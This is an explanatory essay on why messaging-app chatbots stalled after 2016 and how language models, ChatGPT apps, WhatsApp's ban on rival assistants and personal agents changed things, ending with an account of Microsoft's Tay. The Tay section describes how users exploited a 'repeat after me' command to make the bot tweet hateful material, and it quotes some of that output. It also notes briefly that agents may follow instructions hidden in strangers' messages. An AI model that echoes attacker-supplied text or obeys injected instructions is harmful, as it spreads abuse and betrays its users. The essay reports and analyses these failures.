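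By April 2017 Messenger had versions of most of these features, but it still did not become another WeChat. One reason may be that WeChat solved problems that were worse in China. Grover describes a slow App Store and customers reluctant to download large apps over mobile data. WeChat's wallet was also one of two payment services that almost every Chinese website and app accepted. An American shop could not count on its customers having a card stored in Messenger, and most customers could easily open its website.

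### Finding a bot

Messenger had no bot store in the bot platform's first year. People reached a bot through a link, a QR code, an advertisement, a search or the business's Facebook page. When VentureBeat interviewed developers shortly before F8 2017, almost all asked for better ways to find bots. Capparelli predicted "swift mass adoption" if Facebook gave bots a section at the top of the app, as it had for Stories, its disappearing photo and video posts.

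Facebook recommended about 20 bots, but users saw them only after tapping the search bar. An algorithm favoured the bots with the most engagement, and by early 2017 it was recommending some that served sexually explicit material. In the days after VentureBeat reported this, the list shrank to one or two bots and sometimes to none.

Rosenberg, by then a former Messenger product manager, said Facebook had never built a store because there was not yet "a wide range of great experiences" to put in it. But developers had little reason to spend money on a great bot if nobody would find it. In *Chatbots were the next big thing in 2016*, Lee quotes the product designer Dave Feldman, who thought Facebook, Slack and the others should have solved this by building good bots themselves and giving developers more help with design and engineering.

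The Discover tab, introduced in April 2017, gave developers much of what they had asked for but did not produce mass adoption. In *Messenger Updates Platform and Launches New Tools to Drive More Valuable Conversations*, Helwick (2019) announced that Facebook would phase out the tab to simplify the app. Marketing Dive reported that after a redesign in early 2020, users could reach bots only through search, Facebook pages and advertisements.

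Facebook would probably have kept the tab if many people had used it. But Facebook also had a commercial reason to drop the tab, because it sold ads, the main alternative. Helwick told AdExchanger that the company had always thought of ads as "a means to amplify distribution". As early as April 2016, Scientific American's *Facebook Messenger Looks to Shed Bot Baggage* had reported that Facebook wanted companies to pay to reach its users.

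Kik opened its Bot Shop on the same day as its bot platform, but the shop did not bring an audience to the typical bot. By Kik's own count, about half of its bots had 30 subscribers or fewer. This doesn't prove that the shop was useless, since most products in any large shop sell poorly.

Some bots also found users without a shop. NearGroup, which matched strangers for chat dates, had more than 200,000 users a month in early 2017, mainly in Vietnam, India and the Philippines. It did not advertise, but users had to share the bot with a friend if they wanted to talk to more than one person a day. Swelly, the voting bot that had puzzled most of the participants in Jain and colleagues' study, spread because people used it to ask friends which shoes to buy. Its maker counted 2.7 million users across all its apps and bots. A florist's customers have much less reason to share its bot.

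Being hard to find probably hurt shopping bots more than social bots, but awareness alone would not have brought shopping bots many users. Glossy reported that in research by GPShopper, a company that built shopping apps, 19% of consumers were familiar with chatbots and 9% thought the technology would improve their shopping. Even if everyone in the 9% already knew about chatbots, fewer than half of the people who knew about them expected them to improve their shopping.

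### Costs, revenue and Everlane's return to email

Simple bots were cheap to build but expensive to keep useful. Grudin cites advice that developers must monitor a bot after release and keep revising it. He describes a customer who had built a bot to replace low-paid employees and was unhappy to learn that he would need both human backup and highly paid engineers, which could easily make the bot cost more than the staff it replaced.

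Small businesses also struggled to tell whether a bot was worth the money. Silvio Porcellana, who sold online marketing tools to such businesses, complained in VentureBeat (2018) that there was no public data comparing sales through bots with sales through other channels. He thought only brands with "big pockets" could afford to experiment without that data.

The few favourable figures came from companies with a stake in bots. Spectrm, a Messenger partner quoted in Helwick's announcement, said clients had reported that their sales conversions doubled. Neither that claim nor Marcus's earlier example of Niki.ai includes what the bots cost to run or how many of the customers would have bought elsewhere.

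Everlane's withdrawal from Messenger in March 2017 is the best known, but it is weaker evidence against bots than the headlines suggested. In 2015, before outside developers could build bots for Messenger, Everlane began using it to send order confirmations and shipping updates and to answer customers' questions. Retail Dive explains that Everlane moved only the notifications to email and that customers could still reach its service staff on Messenger, although The Drum's *Fashion brand Everlane axes Facebook Messenger and reverts to email* (2017) reported that the company would no longer use Messenger to communicate with customers.

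Everlane's Messenger notifications required no language understanding, so the company can't have dropped them because a program misread customers. Everlane told customers only that it had decided to "stick with what we do best", and both companies, Everlane and Facebook, declined to comment further. More than a year earlier, a satisfied customer may have given the likeliest reason in Business Insider's *I just used Facebook Messenger to buy some shirts*. She called the service seamless but noted that the messages contained nothing an email couldn't. Email also let Everlane decide for itself how to write to customers.

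Other fashion companies lost interest too. Burberry and Tommy Hilfiger made bots for their shows in autumn 2016, but by June 2017 Glossy found that few luxury brands had followed. Saks Fifth Avenue instead put messaging in its own iPhone app, where customers could ask questions and buy things without using Facebook.

### Building on a platform that Facebook controlled

Facebook decided how a bot looked, when it could write to people and whether it could operate at all. A developer who had paid for a bot had little power to object when Facebook changed its rules. The Economist's *Bots, the next frontier* reported in 2016 that developers and investors had doubts about Facebook because it had "made life difficult" for people who built apps for its website.

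Suppose a developer spends $60,000 on a bot that should bring in $30,000 a year for four years, or $120,000. If there is a 30% chance each year that a change in Messenger's rules cuts off that year's income and everything after it, the expected total falls to about $53,000. That is less than the bot costs, so the risk alone makes it not worth building. Moving the bot to another platform offered little protection, because the customers would still be on Messenger.

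Facebook (2016) announced the first important rule change in August, four months after the launch. A business could write to someone for 24 hours after that person last responded, and could send one more message after that. Regular updates needed special permission, which Facebook limited to news, productivity and personal trackers such as fitness bots. These updates could not contain promotions. Existing bots had three months to comply.

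Facebook introduced the new menus in March 2017. Capparelli said it had given no warning, and that bugs made his company's bots "unusable and ugly" and cost the company a couple of sales. The loss was small, but it shows how a platform change could leave developers explaining a broken product to clients through no fault of their own.

The pause in approvals a year later was more serious. In March 2018 news broke that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused the data of millions of Facebook users, obtained through a quiz app. On 26 March, Archibong (2018) confirmed in *Facebook Platform Changes in Development* that Facebook had stopped reviewing new apps, including bots. Existing bots kept running, but businesses could not launch new ones.

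*App Review Reopens for Instant Games and Messenger Apps* (Leibowitz, 2018) announced on 17 April that reviews would resume for developers who supported only a few Facebook pages. Agencies that built bots for many clients still had to wait. The marketing agency Tinuiti (2018) dates the general reopening to 1 May, so these agencies, none of which had anything to do with Cambridge Analytica, had gone about six weeks without being able to launch a new client's bot. That summer, Facebook also cut off hundreds of thousands of inactive apps of all kinds that had not applied for a new review, according to *An Update on Facebook App Review* (Archibong, 2018).

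Helwick announced the last and tightest restrictions in August 2019. Only approved news organisations could keep sending regular updates, and businesses would have to buy sponsored messages to send promotions after 24 hours. Facebook (2019) later gave businesses more time to adapt and let them send a single follow-up to people who asked for it. The rules took effect on 4 March 2020, according to *Facebook Messenger Changes and The Future of Chat Marketing* by ManyChat, a company that sold marketing bots. An independent weather bot could then no longer send a forecast every morning to people who wanted one, although daily alerts had been among the few things that brought users back.

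Facebook had a reasonable defence for limiting businesses' messages. Helwick wrote that some businesses had broken the rules on regular updates, and users of news bots had complained about too many notifications. Without limits, Messenger might have filled with promotions like the ones people ignore in their email. The rules protected users but also pushed businesses towards advertising.

But most of these changes came too late to explain the stall. Reviewers had criticised the bots in April 2016, and Facebook had closed M two months before it paused approvals. Mistrust of Facebook didn't keep developers away at the start either, since Engadget reported in September 2016 that 34,000 of them were working on Messenger bots. There were just over 30,000 bots at the time, or about one per developer. Many developers were evidently willing to try building a bot, but the risk may have discouraged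 them from investing more.

### The pull of voice assistants

Amazon's Echo, a speaker that answers spoken requests through Alexa without the user having to pick up a phone, became popular while the messenger bots were losing support. Fox Business' *Facebook's "M" Was Always Doomed* argued in January 2018 that M had failed because it accepted only text and sat inside a messaging app.

This can't explain why M stayed small, because Facebook admitted only a few thousand people and turned others away. Adding voice didn't look like an easy solution either. Chudnovsky had said that Facebook began with text to avoid the added difficulty of recognising speech. Grover pointed out that speaking saves time only when describing a task is quicker than tapping. He used Siri to set a timer at the laundromat, but thought ordering a pizza by voice would take several times as long as using a good screen.

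Voice assistants ran into some of the same problems. In *The man who helped invent virtual assistants thinks they're doomed* (Knight, 2019), Boris Katz, a language researcher at MIT, says that the AI techniques of the time could not make Siri or Alexa truly smart. Grudin adds that the assistants stopped improving much after a few years, were bad at promoting sales and brought in less revenue than their makers had expected. Amazon lost a lot of money on Alexa. Voice assistants may have drawn reporters, developers and investors away from messenger bots, but there is little evidence that they drew away users.

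### Bots that worked without conversation

Bots that accept only taps don't need to understand language, yet they did not replace apps after Facebook made them easy to build, so weak language understanding was not the only obstacle. Peter Buchroithner, whose company made Swelly, said that without a text box a bot could be anything from "a lightweight app" to a kind of website within chat. A shop's bot therefore had to compete with the shop's existing app or website. The Digital Trends reviewer had preferred the 1-800-Flowers website to its button-driven bot.

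These bots are strong evidence that fixing misunderstandings would not have been enough. But we can't tell from these bots whether people would have used one that understood them very well, which companies could not build until language models improved.

Marketing bots lasted partly because they avoided several problems. Helwick's 2019 announcement describes a tool for businesses looking for new customers. Someone taps an advertisement, a bot asks questions to find out whether they are a likely customer, and the business can then continue the conversation. The advertisement brings people to the bot, and fixed questions require little language understanding. A tax adviser may earn enough from one new client to pay for many clicks, and Facebook has a reason to support the bot because it earns money from each advertisement.

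Customer-service bots can pay for themselves by saving staff time, even if they sell nothing. *Organizational Factors Affecting Successful Implementation of Chatbots for Customer Service* draws on 14 interviews at six organisations that had introduced such bots. It found that success depended on how the organisation arranged the work, managed the change, acquired skills, provided resources and measured results. The researchers looked for organisational factors, so they could not show that these mattered more than language understanding. A bot's survival doesn't prove that customers liked it, since Grudin observes that bots found niches, notably where people had no alternative.

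He also describes three bots that suited their tasks and worked well, "even brilliantly", but closed anyway. An airline's check-in assistant, which had the persona of a young woman, attracted so much sexual abuse that the airline soon retired it. Small businesses endorsed another bot, but its customer base grew too slowly to pay for the team that developed and ran it. The makers of the third spent years trying to get it to handle the exceptions in a single task without human help, the problem that had defeated M, and then could not find a large enough market.

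Two of Grudin's three example bots closed for lack of customers, which supports the business explanation. But Grudin chose the examples himself, does not name the bots and does not say whether any of them ran in a messaging app. The button-only bots and the marketing bots strengthen the evidence. Together, these examples suggest that a bot needed a clear advantage over existing services and someone willing to pay for its upkeep. Most shopping bots had neither. The evidence that poor discovery held bots back is moderate, since it hurt bots that people had no reason to share, but better discovery did not rescue them. Facebook's rules made recovery harder but did not cause the original stall, and the evidence that voice assistants contributed is weak.

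Weak language understanding also contributed to the bots' business problems. The team that worked for years to remove humans from one task had to pay for that work, and a bot that handled exceptions more easily could have survived in a smaller market.

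## What happened to bots in messaging apps once language models arrived?

If weak language understanding was the main thing holding back the bots of 2016, they should have revived once language models improved it. The years since 2022 roughly test this, because the models removed most of the old misunderstandings while billions of people kept using the same messaging apps. The test is imperfect, since the new models can also write, translate and explain things, which a florist's bot was never meant to do.

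### One model instead of a chain

The classifiers and taggers of 2016 learned only from examples of the job they were going to do. A language model learns from general text first, with no particular job in mind. For a text made up of words $w_1, \dots, w_T$, training adjusts the model to make this sum as small as possible:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

A language model is trained to give a high probability to the word that comes next in a text. In practice it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It predicts the end of "Lilies are poisonous to" better if it has picked up something about lilies and cats, so it learns facts and ways of phrasing requests without anyone labelling intents.

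Vinyals and Le had trained their 2015 chatbot to predict words too, but on a much narrower range of text, and their network compressed the whole conversation into one set of numbers. The transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, can use every earlier word in its input, so the original order is still available when a customer writes "Actually, make it tulips".

*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana et al., January 2020) describes Google's Meena, which had 2.6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and learned from 40 billion words of social media conversations. The researchers asked people whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. They included the second question because a vague reply like "I don't know" nearly always makes sense. Meena averaged 79% across the two measures, compared with 86% for humans and 56% for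 Mitsuku, the small-talk bot that Jain's participants had kept going back to.

Facebook released Blender three months later. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (Roller, Dinan and colleagues, 2020) describes how it was built. The researchers, including Boureau and Weston from the restaurant experiment, trained the largest version, with 9.4 billion parameters, on Reddit discussions and then on smaller sets of conversations in which people showed knowledge, empathy or a consistent personality. When shown conversations with each bot, 75% of evaluators said they would rather talk to Blender than to Meena. But Blender still contradicted itself and made up facts, and neither bot could place an order.

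The remaining step was to get a model to do what a user asked instead of merely continuing the text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI explained their method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the model trained on about 13,000 of these prompts. The contractors then ranked several of its answers to other requests, and a second network, the reward model, learned to give the preferred answer a higher score. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to request $x$, the loss for a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$ is

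$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Finally, the language model practised giving answers that the reward model scored highly. People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI used much the same method for ChatGPT, which it released on 30 November 2022.

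OpenAI employed about 40 contractors for the 2022 experiment, roughly as many as the "few dozen" trainers behind M, and they did similar work. Facebook's plan to learn from trainers was therefore less misguided than it looked in 2018, but Facebook lacked a model that already covered most of what people talk about. A few thousand corrections could change how such a model handled requests no trainer had seen, so developers no longer needed 300 examples of each kind of rare request.

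The cost changed just as much. In March 2023 OpenAI charged developers $0.002 for 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words. Ten minutes of a trainer's time might have cost $3.30, which would buy more than a million words at that price.

### From understanding an order to placing it

A model that only writes text can still produce a message saying the roses have been sent when they haven't. In June 2023 OpenAI released function calling for developers. The florist's developer describes a function, such as "place order", and the fields it needs. The model fills in the fields from the conversation, prompts the customer for any that are missing, and returns a structured request, which the developer's program checks and carries out. Developers therefore still had to define slots, but they no longer had to write example sentences for them.

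Doing this reliably took longer. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested models as customer-service agents that had to follow a company's rules, use its software and deal with a simulated customer. GPT-4o, then one of the best models, completed fewer than half of the tasks. In the shop setting, its chance of completing the same task eight times in a row was less than one in four. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 completed 89% of the shop tasks in a later version of the test.

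The obstacle of 2016 disappeared in stages. From late 2022 a bot could understand nearly any ordinary message, but for perhaps another two years a shop would have been unwise to let it issue refunds unsupervised. A business bot that failed in 2023 may therefore have failed because the technology was still not good enough.

### Chatbots return to the messaging apps

Snapchat was one of the first messaging apps to add a chatbot built on a language model. My AI, which used OpenAI's technology, opened to all users in April 2023, and by June the company reported that 150 million people had sent it more than 10 billion messages, or about 67 each. Snapchat pinned My AI to the top of everyone's chat list, so nobody had to look for it, but many users complained that they couldn't remove it.

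Facebook, by then renamed Meta, followed on 27 September 2023 with Meta AI, an assistant for WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. In April 2024 it put the assistant into the search bars of its apps, where Messenger had hidden its recommended bots in 2016. Facebook's earlier assistant, M, had never had more than a few thousand users, but Zuckerberg told shareholders in May 2025 that Meta AI had a billion monthly users.

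The two numbers aren't quite comparable. Someone counts as a monthly user of Meta AI after using it once in a month, possibly from a search bar they opened to find a friend. Meta AI's tasks were also easier than M's, since it mostly answered questions and made pictures, while M's tasks included phoning cable companies for users.

Meta's characters did much worse. Meta had announced 28 AI characters alongside the assistant, and many had celebrities' faces. Snoop Dogg played a dungeon master, and Kendall Jenner was a sort of older sister called Billie. According to The Information, Meta offered one star as much as $5 million for a few hours of work. It withdrew the celebrity characters in the summer of 2024, less than a year after launching them, and turned to AI Studio, a tool that let people make their own characters. The language models behind the celebrities were far better than the *Power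 Rangers* bot's scripts, but users evidently still needed a reason to come back.

### Bots for businesses

Bots that answer a business's customers, like the florist's, are the closest thing to a direct test, and their revival was slower. Meta began testing AI agents for this job on WhatsApp and Messenger. In January 2026 its finance chief, Susan Li, told analysts that people in Mexico and the Philippines were having more than a million conversations a week with them. WhatsApp's traffic peaked in 2026 at 30 million messages a second, according to Meta (2026). If each conversation had ten messages, a million of them would equal about a third of a second of that peak traffic. The comparison is unfair to a test in two countries, but it gives an idea of how early the business agents still were three years after ChatGPT.

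By early 2023, before Meta had a language model answering businesses' customers, it was earning money at a rate of $10 billion a year from advertisements that open a conversation with a business. Facebook had started rolling out these advertisements in 2016.

Better models made the clearest difference in customer service. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in February 2024 that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled two thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month, or 2.3 million conversations. That is more than double the 30% reported for Messenger bots, though Klarna was promoting its own product and the requests were different. In 2025 its chief executive conceded that cutting costs had lowered the quality of service, and the company began recruiting people again. The assistant ran in Klarna's own app, so the company did not need Messenger to reach customers who already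 had a question about a payment.

### Plugins, the GPT Store and apps in ChatGPT

OpenAI soon tried to turn ChatGPT into a platform for other companies, as Facebook had done with Messenger. In March 2023 it announced plugins, which let ChatGPT use outside services. Expedia, Instacart and OpenTable were among the first partners. A developer described in ordinary language what the service could do, and the model used that description to determine when to call it, so punctuation of the kind that had confused Poncho was no longer a problem.

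To use a ChatGPT plugin, people had to find it in a store, install it and switch it on, and they could have no more than three active in a conversation. In notes on a 2023 meeting with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, the software entrepreneur Raza Habib wrote that plugins other than web browsing had not found a market. Altman reportedly thought that companies believed they wanted their apps inside ChatGPT, when they really wanted ChatGPT inside their apps. Habib later removed the notes at OpenAI's request. OpenAI closed plugins in April 2024.

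By then OpenAI had introduced a replacement for it, custom GPTs, which were versions of ChatGPT that anyone could set up with written instructions, files and connections to other software. People made more than three million of them in the two months before the GPT Store opened on 10 January 2024. Messenger had taken two years to reach 300,000 bots. Neither OpenAI's count nor Facebook's measured how much people used the bots.

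Other problems from 2016 also returned. In March 2024 TechCrunch found the store filling up with spam, including GPTs that imitated Disney characters with no sign of permission and others that promised to get students' essays past plagiarism checkers. OpenAI had said it would pay American developers based on how much people used their GPTs, but two months after opening the store it was testing payments with only a small group. Developers therefore had little prospect of income from a good GPT, and users had trouble finding one among three million.

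OpenAI's third attempt, apps inside ChatGPT, dealt with discovery more directly. It was introduced in October 2025, with Booking.com, Spotify and Zillow among the first apps. Users can call an app by name, but ChatGPT can also suggest one when it seems relevant. The app can display maps, lists and buttons within the conversation, so someone looking for a flat gets Zillow's map instead of a paragraph about each flat. This is close to what Grover had admired in WeChat's official accounts.

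Buying things in the conversation remained difficult. A week before the apps, OpenAI had launched Instant Checkout, which let customers pay a shop without leaving ChatGPT. In March 2026, Walmart's Daniel Danker told Wired that customers completed purchases in the chat about a third as often as when they clicked through to Walmart's website. That month OpenAI stepped back from the feature and let shops use their own checkouts. A likely explanation for the gap is that a shop's website shows the basket, the delivery options and everything else a customer wants to check before paying. Language understanding cannot explain it, since both groups had used the same chatbot to find the product.

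### WhatsApp shuts out rival chatbots

OpenAI also put a bot on someone else's platform, as developers had done in 2016. It launched ChatGPT on WhatsApp in December 2024 (Kanchwala, 2026, *ChatGPT Bids Farewell To WhatsApp*). Users saved a phone number and wrote to it. They had nothing to install, just as Facebook had promised in 2016. More than 50 million people had used ChatGPT on WhatsApp by October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Continuing your ChatGPT experience beyond WhatsApp* (2025).

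On 15 October 2025 Meta introduced new terms for the interface that connects businesses' systems to WhatsApp, banning general-purpose AI assistants from 15 January 2026. An online travel agent could still use a bot to chat with its customers, but ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and smaller assistants had to leave, making Meta AI the only general-purpose assistant on WhatsApp.

Meta had a commercial reason for the ban besides protecting its own assistant. WhatsApp charges businesses for many of the messages they start, such as promotions, but a reply to a customer who has written first is generally a free "service message". Because a chatbot mostly replies, OpenAI could send many messages through WhatsApp while paying Meta almost nothing.

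Competition authorities in Europe intervened quickly. Italy's authority was already investigating how prominently Meta had placed Meta AI in WhatsApp, and in December it ordered Meta to suspend the ban in Italy. PPC Land's *EU pushes Meta toward interim measures over WhatsApp AI lockout* puts the number of Italian WhatsApp users at 37 million. The European Commission opened a case covering the rest of the European Economic Area (the EU with Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein).

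| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2025 | The Commission opens its investigation |
| 15 January 2026 | The ban takes effect |
| 4 March 2026 | Meta readmits rival assistants for a fee |
| 9 June 2026 | The Commission orders Meta to restore free access |
| 13 July 2026 | ChatGPT returns to WhatsApp in the European Economic Area |
| August 2026 | Meta appeals to the EU's General Court |
| 20 October 2026 | The Commission publishes its full decision |

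The fee did not satisfy the Commission. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, Ribera (2026) said that the fee was too high for rivals to sustain and that Meta had given no convincing justification for changing its policy. Meta also offered a free month in May, according to Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) gave Meta five working days to restore the terms that applied before 15 October 2025. If Meta disobeys, it risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual turnover.

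Meta replied that the Commission had let "some of the largest companies in the world" use a paid product for free. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company as calling this "regulatory overreach" at the expense of the European businesses that do pay. Meta's argument is somewhat persuasive in the case of OpenAI, but less so for a start-up such as the maker of Poke, a text-message assistant, which GDN Online lists among the companies that complained to the Commission.

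According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Meta*, the Italian authority lost competence over its case when the Commission extended its own case to Italy in April 2026, and it closed its file in June. The Commission has yet to decide whether Meta broke the law, and its order lasts until it decides or until June 2029 at the latest. Ferrari and Hirst (2026), in *Meta appeals EU interim antitrust order targeting WhatsApp*, describe Meta's appeal as a test of a power that the Commission rarely uses. The order covers only the European Economic Area, and Europa Press' *ChatGPT vuelve a estar disponible dentro de WhatsApp* (2026) reported ChatGPT's return only there.

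The Commission rejected an argument that rivals don't need WhatsApp, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The figures for ChatGPT largely support Meta. OpenAI counted 800 million weekly users in October 2025. Even if all 50 million people who had ever tried ChatGPT on WhatsApp had used it every week, they would have made up about 6% of that total. But ChatGPT was already famous when it joined WhatsApp, and a new, unknown assistant can't rely on people to seek out its website.

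### Agents that people run themselves

In early 2026 many software developers started using messaging apps to give instructions to an AI program on their own computers, which hardly anyone had planned for in 2016. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger had released the program, now called OpenClaw, for free the previous November. It connects to a language model and works through WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and other apps. Someone on a train can tell it to find a document on the computer at home, answer an email or check in for a flight. By early February, more than 100,000 people had starred the project on the software-sharing site GitHub, and OpenAI hired Steinberger later that month.

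A star is only a bookmark, so it doesn't show regular use, and installing the program took some technical skill. Giving a language model access to one's email and files is also risky, because the model may follow instructions in a stranger's message. But OpenClaw avoids two of the old obstacles. It links to WhatsApp as an extra device on the user's account, much as a laptop does, so it doesn't depend on the business interface that Meta closed to ChatGPT. WhatsApp can still block accounts that it catches using unofficial software. The florist also doesn't need to build anything, because an agent that can operate a browser can order from the florist's existing website.

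In 2016, Nadella imagined that Cortana would contact a hotel's bot on a traveller's behalf. Newer agents mostly work without such bots. The user controls the agent from a chat window while it runs elsewhere. This suits tasks that the user can describe in one sentence and the agent takes 20 minutes to finish, because the extra time spent typing rather than tapping hardly matters.

Large companies have moved in the same direction. Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in August 2026, and by October more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). That is a fast start, but the number of those people who still give it work after a year will be more interesting. Facebook never published that kind of figure for its bots.

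### Which explanations of the stall hold up

Weak language understanding looks like a more important cause than it did in 2018, at least for assistants that were meant to handle any request. M and Meta AI came from the same company and reached people through the same apps. Meta could afford to offer Meta AI to everybody largely because a model had replaced the human trainers. Better placement in the apps helped, but M would have failed with any placement as long as a person had to check its replies.

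ChatGPT's success also weakens the case against the empty text box. ChatGPT launched with little more than a box to type in, and hundreds of millions of people learned to use it. The box did little harm because ChatGPT, unlike Poncho, could usually give a useful answer. The claim that M was bound to fail because it accepted only text looks even weaker, since ChatGPT had no voice feature for most of its first year.

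For shopping bots, the evidence points the other way. Plugins had a capable model behind them and still found few users, although this may have been because models were unreliable in 2023. Walmart's result is stronger evidence, because it involved a much better model and a well-known shop, and customers still preferred to pay on a page they could look over. Grover's objection to ordering pizza by conversation still holds after ten years of progress in AI.

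The difficulty of finding good bots now looks like a stronger explanation for the stall than the evidence from 2016 alone suggested. OpenAI had the world's best-known chatbot, but its catalogue, like Facebook's, was large, offered few ways to tell good entries from bad, and earned developers little money. Most of the chatbots that reached a mass audience inside messaging apps were ones the app's owner had put in front of every user. Platform owners' control over bots did not cause the 2016 stall, but it is a risk for developers, and the WhatsApp ban was a far more severe example of it than anything Facebook did to them in those years.

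People installed the ChatGPT app in enormous numbers, and when WhatsApp expelled ChatGPT, OpenAI could tell its users to download the app. Of the industry's beliefs in 2016, this most undermines one that nearly everyone held, that people were too tired of apps to install another.

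## How did Microsoft's Tay fail within a day?

The shopping bots lost their users gradually, as people tried them and saw little reason to return. Tay, the best-known bot of 2016, attracted many users at once and failed within 16 hours. Microsoft released it on 23 March on Twitter, Kik and the group-messaging app GroupMe. According to Microsoft's description, quoted in Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016), the project aimed to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24 and to research "conversational understanding".

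Tay wrote in the slang of a 19-year-old American woman. It told jokes, shared horoscopes, played games such as Two Truths and a Lie, and commented on selfies people sent. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) reports that Microsoft built Tay on the technology of XiaoIce, its popular Chinese chatbot, and trained it partly on banter by improv comedians.

### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Tay's first tweet, on Wednesday morning, was a drawn-out "hello world". Users of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for pranks and extreme politics, started a thread about Tay the same day. For about six hours they tried to provoke the bot more or less at random. Then a Twitter user noticed that Tay would repeat whatever followed the words "repeat after me", and instructions appeared on 4chan within minutes.

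Tay went on to tweet Holocaust denial, calls for genocide and an insult to Zoe Quinn, a game developer and frequent target of Gamergate, an online harassment campaign. "Wow it only took them hours to ruin this bot for me," Quinn wrote. Microsoft spent hours deleting the worst tweets, as The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) reported, and then took Tay offline. MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) put Tay's total by then at more than 96,000 tweets, which is an average of 100 a minute.

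Microsoft's explanation changed over the next two days. In an early statement in Fortune (2016), the company described the tweets as a side effect of learning: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." It then blamed a coordinated effort by some users. On 25 March Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction*. He took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time" and promised to bring Tay back only when the company could better anticipate malicious intent.

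Tay came back by accident five days later. Microsoft was still repairing the bot, according to The Star's *Microsoft's artificial intelligence 'chatbot' messes up again on Twitter* (2016). Alphr's *Microsoft briefly reinstates Tay* (2016) quotes the company as saying it had "inadvertently activated" Tay during testing. Meyer (2016), in *Microsoft’s Tay ‘AI’ Bot Returns, Disastrously*, saw no racism this time, though one tweet was about smoking drugs in front of the police. Tay also began repeating the message "You are too fast, please take a rest..."

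Business Insider's *Microsoft's genocidal AI chatbot is broken again* guessed that Tay's repeated warning was an automatic reply to anyone who wrote too often. International Business Times noticed that each of these tweets began with Tay's own Twitter handle. Together, these observations explain the fault. A tweet that contains an account's handle counts as a message to that account, so each warning was also a new message to Tay. Because it arrived too soon after the last one, the program sent another warning. This loop could run without more messages from users, and it filled the feeds of Tay's 214,000 followers until Microsoft made the account private. Later that day, Nadella presented his plan for bots at Build.

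### Which offensive tweets did Tay copy?

Tay's "repeat after me" feature is the best-documented cause of the offensive tweets, because many of the requests were public. Walker (2016) called it "a poorly conceived piece of programming". In NPR's *Internet Trolls Turn A Computer Into A Nazi* (2016), the BuzzFeed reporter Alex Kantrowitz described it as a game that Microsoft had programmed. He said people turned to it in frustration when asking Tay questions failed to produce bigoted answers. His account fits the six hours of trial and error on 4chan and suggests that Tay's ordinary replies were harder to corrupt than its reputation implies.

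Microsoft never confirmed that a programmer had written the command. Tay could conceivably have learned the behavior from its training data, but a command that accepts almost any text looks like a hand-written rule. Repetition was also an old technique for keeping a conversation going, and Fortune compared Tay's repetition to that of SmarterChild, a chatbot from around 2000.

Other offensive tweets were not copies. When someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) discusses a worse case, in which someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened and Tay answered that "it was made up". Tay also sent an offensive reply to MIT Technology Review's reporter and another user, though she had not tried to provoke one. The user had asked Tay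 to summarise a Wikipedia entry, and the reporter had told him she doubted it could, since it had already failed to say whether it preferred Katy Perry's music to Taylor Swift's.

| Tweet | Copied on command? | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| A white supremacist slogan | Yes | A user asked Tay to repeat it |
| "Swag alert" on pictures of Hitler | Probably not | Users exploited the feature that commented on photographs |
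| Hitler as "the inventor of atheism" | No | A question about Ricky Gervais |
| The Holocaust "was made up" | No | A question about whether it happened |
| An accusation of rape against Taylor Swift | No | A reporter's remark about pop music |
| A claim that George W. Bush "did 9/11" | Unclear | MIT Technology Review quotes the tweet alone |

Nobody outside Microsoft can say how many tweets belong in each group. One clue to the number of deletions is a drop in Tay's reported total. Neff and Nagy put it at about 93,000 tweets at the end of April, about 3,000 fewer than MIT Technology Review had reported in March. If Microsoft deleted the missing tweets, they would make up about 3% of the total, but some may have come from the harmless loop.

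### Did Tay learn from its abusers?

The usual account is that Tay became racist because racist users taught it to. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) says that Tay "internalized some of the language" of its abusers and repeated it unprompted, citing its reply about Gervais.

That reply shows that Tay could produce an offensive sentence nobody had dictated, but not where the sentence came from. Neff and Nagy describe XiaoIce and Tay as programs that store past conversations, search them for similar situations, and rank the possible answers. Such a program could find a remark about Hitler and atheism in data that Microsoft had collected before the launch. MIT Technology Review also blamed the data, saying Tay was trained on "a bunch of nasty tweets", but Microsoft described the data only as anonymised and public.

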